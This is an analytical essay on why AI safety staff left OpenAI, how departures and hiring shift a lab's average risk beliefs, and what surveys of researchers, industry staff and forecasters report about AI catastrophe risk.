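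The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether a fourth team has closed. The newspaper reported that OpenAI shut down its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, at the end of July 2026 (relayed in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says it did not disband the team, and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Both agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for these subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

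Closing a team can reduce its members' influence, and it can lead them to resign. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness, described this under oath in the Musk trial. OpenAI told her team that it would dissolve and invited its members to look for other jobs in the company. Campbell did not see any that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, so she left. (The Mendocino Voice's account of her testimony places the end of Superalignment at the same time, in late 2024, but it had closed in May.)

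Campbell might still work at OpenAI, with the same beliefs, if the team had survived.

### Agreements that kept leavers quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed violated it, according to the Vox report that Willison (2024) quotes. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was likely worth millions of dollars. Obsolete dates the practice to 2019 or earlier.

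Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. Vox published its first report on the terms the week Sutskever and Leike resigned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). In his apology, he called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed while running OpenAI (quoted in Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*).

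On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released "a majority" of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), so some may still have been bound.

Staff who signed could leave with their shares as long as they kept quiet, so OpenAI could lose its most worried people without the public learning what worried them. Saunders may be an example. He gave no reasons in February, but in August he and Kokotajlo wrote to a California state senator that OpenAI's objections to an AI safety bill did "not seem in good faith", an opinion he may already have held in February.

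The terms also skewed the evidence from people who did speak. Someone who gives up most of their family's wealth to keep the right to criticize is probably angrier or more frightened than most people who left, so Kokotajlo's views are a poor guide to what colleagues who signed believed. Praise is also hard to interpret. Sutskever expressed confidence in OpenAI nine days before the company changed its policy, when criticism could still cost a former employee a fortune. He may have been sincere, but his statement is weak evidence either way.

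Until the policy changed, comparing what OpenAI's staff said before and after they left was therefore a poor way to tell whether they had kept quiet while employed. Brundage, Ngo and Adler all spoke publicly after the change, so their accounts deserve more weight. Even then, other confidentiality agreements remained in force. The Decoder reported in May 2024 that those from when Kokotajlo was hired still prevented him from saying everything.

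### How many safety staff left

In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman that of about 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI, about 16 remained. He described people giving up individually, without coordinating. By those figures, about 14 people, or 47%, had left. Goldman's article calls this nearly half, but Obsolete later cited it as more than half.

This count comes from one former employee, who made it four months after leaving, but press reports name a similar number of people. Goldman lists ten people who left besides Kokotajlo. Adding Kokotajlo, Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov and Cullen O'Keefe, a safety researcher who left in April, makes 15, though some of the 15 may not have been among Kokotajlo's 30.

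Fortune added OpenAI's reply to the article the next day. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate about AI risks was crucial. In the published reply, OpenAI did not dispute Kokotajlo's figure or give another.

Ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain a loss of this size. According to SignalFire, OpenAI retains 67% of its staff over two years, which means about 18% leave each year. At that rate, about four of the 30 would have left in the first eight months of 2024, but Kokotajlo counted 14. The comparison is rough, but safety staff seem to have left OpenAI at more than three times the usual rate.

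The count covers people's jobs and doesn't measure their views on risk, so it can't show that the most worried of the 30 were the ones who left. It also appears to cover only the original group, which would exclude anyone OpenAI hired to replace those who left.

### Fourteen exits and 944 hires

OpenAI had about 770 employees when the staff wrote their letter and about 1,700 by the time Brundage resigned. The risk estimates in the following example are invented. If the 30 people working on AGI safety put the risk at 40% and the other 740 employees put it at 8%, the average is 9.25%.

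When 14 of the 30 leave, the average falls by 0.57 points, to 8.68%. The 756 people who stay need 944 new colleagues to bring the total to 1,700. What happens to the average then depends on what those new colleagues believe:

| | Hires at 5% | Hires at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Average before | 9.25% | 9.25% |
| Effect of 14 departures | −0.57 points | −0.57 points |
| Effect of 944 hires | −2.04 points | +1.85 points |
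| Average after | 6.6% | 10.5% |

In both columns, hiring has more than three times the effect of the departures. The 14 people who left were 1.8% of the original staff, so their leaving could not have moved the average by more than 1.8 points, whatever anyone believed. Even if all 30 had left, the average in this example would have fallen by 1.25 points.

The hires, by contrast, make up 56% of the later staff. If they put the risk one percentage point lower than the people who stayed, they lower the average by 0.56 points, about as much as the 14 departures did. If they put it about one point higher, at 9.7%, they offset the departures and the average returns to 9.25%.

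The example also assumes that only safety staff left. At the turnover implied by SignalFire's figure, about 140 of the 770 would have left within a year. If the other 126 all put the risk at 8%, departures lower the average by 0.43 points instead of 0.57, because many unworried people also leave. OpenAI then needs 1,070 hires to reach 1,700. Those hires lower the average by 2.40 points if they put the risk at 5%, and raise it by 2.01 points if they put it at 12%. Hiring therefore matters even more with this more realistic turnover.

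Nobody has measured which column is closer to the truth. Campbell testified that OpenAI shifted its focus from research toward commercial products during her years there. Its senior recruits in 2024 included a chief financial officer and a chief product officer. A company that hires for product work might attract people who worry less about catastrophe, but someone who joins to sell software may also think AI is more dangerous than its engineers do.

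### Influence over decisions

Counting everyone equally probably understates the effect of losing senior people, because Sutskever and Leike had more say over the company's research than two typical employees. Suppose ten people make the main decisions about safety and product releases. Three put the risk at 40% and seven put it at 8%, so the group's average is 17.6%. If two of the three leave and their replacements put the risk at 8%, the average falls to 11.2%.

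That is a fall of 6.4 points from two replacements, about eleven times the effect of 14 departures on the average for the whole staff. A lab's decisions could therefore come to reflect much less concern about catastrophe while a survey of all its employees showed almost no change. If a lab instead hired hundreds of unworried people but the same worried group kept control of releases, the survey could show much less concern while the lab's decisions barely changed.

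The overall effect of the changes among OpenAI's actual decision-makers is harder to work out. The board lost three safety-focused directors after the crisis, and Campbell was concerned that the new members lacked similar safety experience. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry out of a senior safety role, according to Obsolete. But in May the company set up a committee to make recommendations on safety and security, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to the board. Brundage called recent additions to the board steps in the right direction. In the invented group, if one of the two replacements is also at 40%, the average falls only to 14.4%.

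### Whether the exits made OpenAI complacent

These events seem to fit Yudkowsky's idea of evaporative cooling, in which the most worried people leave, the remaining staff hear fewer warnings, and the company becomes complacent. The first step has some support, since safety staff left unusually fast. The last step requires that their leaving made the remaining staff less worried or the company less careful.

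There is some evidence that the departures removed dissent. In his farewell message, which Obsolete reproduces, Brundage said that colleagues were sad to lose someone who was often willing to raise concerns. He urged them to speak up and warned against groupthink. Kokotajlo also warned about groupthink, telling Goldman that majority opinion and incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside a company. He therefore found it unsurprising that companies concluded that winning the race to AGI would be good for humanity. These are plausible accounts of how the remaining staff could become less worried, but neither man reported that anyone's estimate of the risk had fallen.

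The order of events fits this explanation poorly. According to Meyer's sources, staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. OpenAI presented the model the same week Sutskever and Leike resigned, and before most of the departures Kokotajlo counted. Kokotajlo also said his concerns about the culture began before the board crisis. If OpenAI was already cutting corners, the departures were at least partly a response to the problem, though they may also have made it worse.

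Employees who left cited distrust of the leadership more often than a change in their views about AI. Kokotajlo and Ngo both wrote about trust. Murati, whose job often involved settling arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team, testified in 2026 that Altman said opposite things to different people. She also called him deceptive at times, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*.

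Losing faith in an employer may also raise someone's estimate of the risk. If Kokotajlo's estimate rose between 2022 and his resignation, surveys taken in 2022 and late 2024 would both have missed the change.

Better offers explain some of the exits. Sutskever's new company soon raised $1 billion, or about $100 million per employee, according to Hetzner. Schulman and Leike joined Anthropic. Money is a poor explanation for the departures of Kokotajlo, who expected to lose most of what his family owned, and Brundage, who planned to work for a nonprofit.

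Other employees left because the company's decisions about which work to support had changed their jobs. Campbell's team closed, and Brundage's role had shrunk.

The staff who left may also have been wrong about the risk. Goldman notes that prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, considered the AI safety community's focus on threats to humanity overblown. If they were right, a fall in the average estimate of the risk at OpenAI would have made that average more accurate. They also thought AGI was decades away, and AI has progressed much faster since 2024 than that view would suggest, but this alone does not settle how dangerous AGI would be.

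The main evidence against lasting complacency is that OpenAI kept hiring people who worried about safety. Jasmine Wang came back in 2025 after leading a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. In their October 2026 letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that until the previous week staff had been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly. They also mentioned that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development, more than ten times the size of the group Kokotajlo counted.

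The three wrote the letter because OpenAI had just fired them. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. They deny wrongdoing and say their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They argue that the firing damaged an open culture, which gives them a reason to describe the earlier culture favourably. Their account also conflicts with Kokotajlo's claim of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI risk in 2024. However, the culture may have improved in between, and publishing research is different from objecting internally.

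Around the same time, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team. He criticized the company's practice of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge, and said the time for trial and error was over, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). Two years after Brundage left, OpenAI still employed people worried enough about its approach to resign.

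## Who takes safety jobs and who takes capabilities jobs

Most of the people who left OpenAI over safety had worked on safety. They may have worried more about catastrophe than the colleagues who built the models, but their job titles are only indirect evidence of that. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked people in different jobs about this worry and found a wide gap between their answers.

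### Field's survey

Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of the recipients had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which funded the survey. Of the respondents, 66% were academics, 16% were engineers or researchers in industry, 9% worked on AI safety, and 8% did something else.

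Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average answers to five of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
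| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers and industry staff were two points apart on whether the risks are overstated, on a scale that spans only four. But industry staff leaned towards agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned, and they were the least likely of the three groups to call safety work a waste of time. Someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want people to work on it. These answers are not probabilities, so they cannot be converted into the risk beliefs used in the earlier examples.

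The groups were small. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh and every average for industry staff is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which implies about seven people in the first group and 14 in the second. Given how widely answers varied across the whole sample, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two groups of this size by about half a point. The two-point gap on whether the risks are overstated is more than three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Chance could more easily explain the gaps of about one point on how far away AGI is and on whether researchers should be concerned.

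The sample is a more serious limitation. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, and the industry staff could have worked at any company that employs machine learning engineers, so neither group represents the staff of frontier labs. Field also warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

The survey also asked how well people knew four ideas from the safety literature. Of those surveyed, 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Only 23% knew scalable oversight that well (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves), and 21% knew instrumental convergence that well (the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue subgoals such as self-preservation whatever their final aim). Only 8% knew coherent extrapolated volition that well (the proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser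 and better informed). The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but its results show that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

People who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

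Field partly tested that idea within the survey by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short readings and then asking for the same ratings again. Three warned of danger: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an essay by the technologist Bill Joy, and a passage from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed in 2024. The fourth was a WIRED news story that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Answers moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to rule out chance. Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario had about the same effect as the news story.

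Only 87 people reached that stage, about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A few minutes' reading is also very different from months of study. Still, the result counts against the simplest version of the familiarity explanation, that sceptics would change their minds if somebody showed them the argument.

### Why the gap exists

Selection could produce the whole gap in concern about risk between safety and capabilities staff if worried people choose safety work and unworried people choose capabilities work. New recruits in each group would then be as worried on their first day as colleagues in the same group who had been there for years.

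If socialization explains the difference instead, meaning that the job changes the person, recruits to safety and capabilities work should start with similar beliefs and then drift apart. Safety researchers regularly look for ways that models can go wrong, while capabilities researchers work to improve models among colleagues who welcome the improvements. The gap in beliefs should be widest among long-serving staff, and people who switch teams should gradually take on the outlook of the team they join.

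Familiarity with the arguments about AI risk could also influence both what people believe and which jobs they take. Someone might read the arguments, become worried and then apply for a safety job. If so, new safety and capabilities recruits would differ in how worried they were only as much as they differed in what they had read, and a capabilities engineer who knew the arguments as well as a safety researcher would be just as worried. The gap would be larger among long-serving staff only if safety work kept teaching people arguments that capabilities work did not.

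Field surveyed each person only once, so the answers fit all three explanations. Familiarity with AI risk concepts may also be as much a result of worry as a cause of it, because people who find their first article on AI risk unconvincing have little reason to go on and learn what instrumental convergence means.

Comparing new recruits with long-serving staff would help, but it could mislead. Suppose a capabilities team takes on 100 people, of whom ten put the risk at 30% and the rest at 5%, for an average of 7.5%. Over three years, five of the ten more worried people transfer to safety teams, and the 95 who remain average 6.3%. If the next group of recruits also averages 7.5%, the long-serving staff will seem to have become less worried on the job, though nobody changed their mind. Only a survey that followed the same people, including those who switched teams or left, would avoid this mistake.

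Selection probably explains much of the gap for safety jobs, because people who apply for an AI safety fellowship have usually decided that the subject matters before any lab employs them. There is less reason to assume that selection explains the views of capabilities staff, who may have chosen their work for the pay or the technical interest without thinking much about catastrophe.

### A survey of people who already worry

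An extreme case of selection is a February 2026 survey of people attending a summit on existential risk. The organizers described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and related fields, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Nobody gave an estimate below 5%, and nine gave 70% or more.

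The organizers cautioned that most people who work on existential risk have already concluded that it deserves their attention. Suppose 900 of 1,000 AI experts put the risk at 2% and the other 100 put it at 25%. If only those 100 attend the summit, the median there is 25%, but the median among all 1,000 is 2%. The summit's figure is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, which the large surveys of the whole field are better suited to measure.

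The attendees' estimates ran from 5% to 95%, so selection did not make them agree. Some of that spread comes from the wording of the question. One respondent, for example, put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

Another attendee said that most existing AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the labs. If that is right, labs fill their safety teams with people who, much like the fellows in Field's sample, were worried about AI risk before they arrived.

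### The dispute over joining

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to work at a lab, and the advice they follow affects who ends up in each role. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good, offers the best-known guidance. In 2023 it guessed that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might help. It also warned that fundraising, marketing and making large training runs more efficient could all be harmful.

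80,000 Hours' advice is now stricter. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially rewritten in August 2024) recommends work aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as safety research, some governance work and information security. It tells readers to avoid most other jobs at these companies, from model scaling to sales and human resources, unless they trust the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about it.

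If worried people follow this advice, safety and capabilities staff will differ in how worried they are even if neither job changes anyone's mind, though nobody has counted how many people follow it. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other positions, so some people who meant to work only on safety may end up building more capable models.

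Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains the decision. Carlsmith puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in such a catastrophe. Carlsmith joined because a frontier lab is unusually well placed to do things such as testing safety methods on the most advanced models, sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. Carlsmith also thought the role suited them unusually well, and believes someone can do good inside an organization that does harm overall.

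The case for refusing lab jobs starts from the premise that any skilled employee helps the lab. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that frontier labs mainly produce research that speeds up the arrival of superhuman machines, and that no lab is on track to make such machines safe. It extends this argument to safety jobs because labs often use alignment research to improve their products. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers, which it says made chatbots marketable.

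A common defence of taking a lab job is that somebody else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak, even though it favours some lab jobs. A company presumably offers someone a job because it expects them to do it better than the next candidate would, so if the work is harmful, they would probably do more harm than that candidate.

Joining a lab to work on safety may also lend it legitimacy. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. When Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Fortune (2024) similarly suggested that a demonstrated commitment to safety could become more important in the competition for AI talent. That summer, Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*,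 wanted careers bodies to stop advertising OpenAI's vacancies. The person who runs the 80,000 Hours job board replied that it had already limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work.

Carlsmith acknowledges both problems. The post describes disagreements with Anthropic partly so that readers will not mistake the move for a general endorsement. Carlsmith mostly accepts the downside raised by critics who say Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent.

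The most important claim about beliefs is that labs change the people who join them. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, says that one worried recruit won't influence a company of 1,000 and that the influence "goes entirely the other way". *Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns newcomers under the heading "You Will Be Assimilated". The 2023 advice from 80,000 Hours described the mechanism more carefully, saying that a person might change their mind "without ever encountering an argument that you'd currently endorse", just because the people around them think differently. The current version adds that most employees will be honest about the company's merits, but that they are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions". Newcomers who check their doubts with colleagues are therefore asking a group that is missing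 many of the doubters.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Elmore, said that the idea of inevitable corruption did not match their impression of people at labs. Neither gave a count of worried recruits who had changed their minds. A change of mind would not by itself prove corruption, since colleagues sometimes have good arguments.

Carlsmith's case could become a small test of this. Their views on AI risk were on record before they joined, and they wrote in the 2025 post that they are "substantially more worried about classic existential risk from misalignment" than a typical person at Anthropic. Their precautions include staying in touch with people who disagree with the company and keeping their finances secure enough to leave. But they declined to promise never to move closer to their colleagues' views, because Carlsmith might learn something that justified it. If their estimate of the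 risk falls in a few years, outsiders will be able to see the change and read the reasons, though they may still disagree about whether evidence or working at Anthropic caused it.

### What each choice does to a capabilities team

An invented lab has 90 capabilities staff who put the risk at 5% and 20 safety staff who put it at 30%. Each team has ten vacancies. Ten engineers who put the risk at 30% are deciding whether to apply. If they stay away from a team, the lab fills its vacancies with less worried people: at 5% for capabilities work and 15% for safety work. Once both teams are full, the averages are:

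| What the ten engineers do | Capabilities team | Safety team | Whole lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take capabilities jobs | 7.5% | 25% | 11.5% |
| Take safety jobs | 5% | 30% | 10.8% |
| Refuse to join | 5% | 25% | 9.6% |

If worried people take only safety jobs, the capabilities team stays as unworried as it would be if they had refused to join the lab. Hiring alone makes that team more worried only if worried people take capabilities jobs, which 80,000 Hours mostly advises them to avoid. They would also be helping to build more powerful models, so a more worried team could still make the world more dangerous.

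The averages could then change as colleagues influence one another. Derek Shiller, replying to Remmelt, bet that capabilities researchers would take safety more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried than if they talked only to each other. Elmore expects the worried person to change instead. Both could be right about the same team. Suppose the ten engineers take capabilities jobs, and whenever two colleagues talk, each moves the same distance towards the other's view. Eventually all 100 people put the risk at 7.5%. The newcomers' estimates fall by 22.5 points and their 90 colleagues' rise by 2.5, but the team's average stays the same.

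The newcomers' change would be much easier to notice. If one newcomer in a company of 1,000 put the risk at 30%, everyone else put it at 5%, and all of them moved to the average, the newcomer would drop to 5.025%, apparently giving in completely, while the other 999 would each rise by only 0.025 percentage points. A commenter on Elmore's post, Jason, suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which cannot be true of everyone. Influence may also be unequal in practice. If pay and the wish to fit in make newcomers yield more than they persuade, the team's average falls below 7.5%. If the newcomers have better arguments, it rises above that.

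Safety staff can also influence the capabilities team if the two groups mix. If everyone in the invented lab talked equally, and each pair of colleagues again met halfway, capabilities staff's estimate of the risk would rise from 5% to 10.8% if the ten engineers took safety jobs and to 9.6% if they refused to join. Having the engineers on the safety team would therefore add at most 1.2 points, and nothing if the teams never talked. A lab that wanted its capabilities staff to hear from worried colleagues might achieve more by seating the two teams together than by enlarging the safety team.

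A visible safety team could also affect who applies for capabilities jobs. If Remmelt is right that it attracts idealistic researchers, some of them will be more worried about risk than the people the lab would otherwise have hired, and the capabilities team's average risk estimate will rise. Remmelt objects to attracting these researchers because they help the lab advance faster. But a safety team might also lower capabilities staff's estimates by reassuring them that somebody else is handling the problem. No one has measured either effect.

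Jason asked what would happen if the worried staff left and labs replaced them with less worried people. Elmore answered that "almost nothing would change at the labs", because the companies follow their own agenda whoever fills the jobs. In the invented lab, replacing the worried staff would lower the average level of worry. Elmore argues that this average has little effect on what a company does, so worried people would achieve more by speaking out and pressing for regulation. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* reaches a similar conclusion, citing the departures at OpenAI as evidence that attempts to steer a lab from inside have already failed.

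Some people who leave a lab keep working on safety. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes moving to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Benton believes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. When a worried employee makes a move like this, the average level of concern inside the lab falls, but they can still use their expertise to scrutinize labs from outside.

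Elmore also argues that some people avoid talking about the danger because they hope a lab will hire them one day, or because they do not want to fall out with friends who work at one. If so, outsiders may be more worried than they say in public, which would make their public statements a poor standard of comparison for lab staff. Cotton-Barratt thought that people seeking jobs in AI policy had even stronger reasons for caution, and that working at a lab could give someone a better platform for warnings.

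Many of the people labs now recruit will do neither safety nor capabilities work. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found a fast increase in openings for go-to-market roles, which involve selling products and getting customers to use them. As with Anthropic's growth, hiring people who are less worried about risk for these jobs would lower a lab's average level of worry, even if its safety and capabilities teams were as worried as before.

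## What surveys find inside and outside AI companies

Field's survey included too few people from industry to show what staff at frontier labs believe. Larger surveys allow a better comparison between company staff and other experts, and they find little difference on most questions. But most of those questions are about how fast AI will advance and how it will affect the economy. Very few surveys report how likely company staff think a catastrophe is.

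### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how people make predictions and how accurate those predictions are. In June 2025 it began a series of roughly monthly surveys, which it introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The Institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, who predicted events unusually well in past forecasting tournaments, and to 1,400 members of the American public.

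The Institute recruited experts for their standing. Of the 76 computer scientists, 41 are professors, and 30 of those work at top-20 institutions. The policy group includes staff from think tanks such as RAND and Brookings. None of the groups is a random sample of its profession, and people willing to answer long questionnaires for three years may differ from their colleagues.

After the first three surveys, the Institute compared every pair of expert groups on their forecasts of AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) differed significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. The Institute concluded that the professions did not differ systematically. The excess over 20 is weak evidence against that conclusion, because the same people answered all the questions, so the comparisons are not independent.

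The panel's industry members broadly agreed with the other experts, contrary to the common belief that people at AI companies expect faster progress than everyone else. That belief may come largely from what the companies' leaders say. In January 2025, for example, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The panel's median expert expected much slower progress.

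However, the industry group is weak evidence about frontier labs. Only 20 of its 76 members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chip company. If those 20 put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the other 56 put it at 5%, the group's mean would be 8.9% but its median would be 5%. Comparing medians would therefore miss the difference.

Some of the panel's questions also measure people's own beliefs only indirectly. To forecast the pace of progress by 2030, panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios as closest to reality. The Institute first reported these shares as probabilities, then corrected its wording after readers objected. People who disagree about the future can still agree about how a panel will vote, so such questions may make groups look more alike than they are.

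### Economic forecasts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared employees of AI companies with academic economists, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in all five groups gave the same forecast, that the American economy would grow by 2.5% a year. This is faster than the usual baseline forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

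The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 industry and policy experts, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It counts industry and policy experts as one group, so fewer than 52 of them must have been company employees.

Two groups can have the same median forecast for economic growth and still hold very different views about catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk of human extinction at 20% can still forecast 2.5% growth, because they base the forecast on the future they think most likely, in which extinction does not happen.

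Karger and colleagues asked experts to imagine rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many mental and physical tasks. In that scenario, experts on average expected economic growth of around 4% and a fall in labour force participation from 62% to 55% by 2050. They disagreed about the economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to affect it differently, and much less because they expected such AI at different times. If the same is true of catastrophe, two groups could agree on when powerful AI will arrive and still disagree widely about how dangerous it will be.

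### Forecasts of catastrophe

The panel turned to catastrophe in its ninth survey, in May and June 2026. It defined an AI catastrophe as one that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probabilities for two scenarios:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
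|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

Of the panel's figures, these come closest to measuring beliefs about risk, though they leave out a permanent loss of control that kills few people. They also combine all the experts' answers, so they can't be used to compare how worried industry members and economists are.

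The two scenarios show how a gap could arise. Suppose an engineer at a lab and a professor both accept the figures for 2100, which are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The engineer thinks rapid progress is 80% likely, and the professor thinks it is 20% likely. If we ignore anything between slow and rapid, the engineer's overall estimate is 8.4% and the professor's is 3.6%. The engineer's estimate is more than twice as high, although they agree on how dangerous AI would be in each scenario.

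Older evidence suggests that groups differ more on catastrophe than on progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) cites a 2022 study of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', though it is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%. In the panel's first three surveys, by contrast, superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from experts on 69% of the forecasts about AI progress. The industry members' agreement with other experts about progress is therefore a poor guide to whether they agree about catastrophe.

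Estimates also depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted any loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. Its 272 specialists judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030.

### Asking the same people twice

The panel's main advantage is that it surveys the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that this lets researchers track how individuals revise their beliefs.

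In summer 2025 the Institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. It repeated the question in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports these averages for people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

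| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Each pair of averages covers the same people, so arrivals and departures cannot have caused these changes. Individual answers moved more than the averages suggest, because increases and decreases largely cancelled out. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than a level, and 11% lowered it by more than a level.

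Two separate samples could not have shown whether experts changed their minds. If the Institute had replaced a fifth of its experts with people whose answers were one level higher, the average would have risen by the same 0.20 even if no one had changed their mind. Asking people what they believed a year ago would not solve this, because they may misremember.

However, the panel also has attrition, as the 264 are only about two-thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters at launch. If the people whose views changed most were also the most likely to miss the later survey, the published changes are smaller than the true ones.

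A higher level also doesn't mean a stronger belief in risk, since human extinction and a cure for every disease would both count as enormous effects. The rise may reflect faster progress than people expected. In the same survey, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR, which tracks this measure, reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed.

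### Main worries and probabilities

Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other about extinction. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey of over 4,000 researchers in industry, academia and government across more than 90 countries. When asked what worried them most about AI, about 3% named existential risk. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave a median probability of 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

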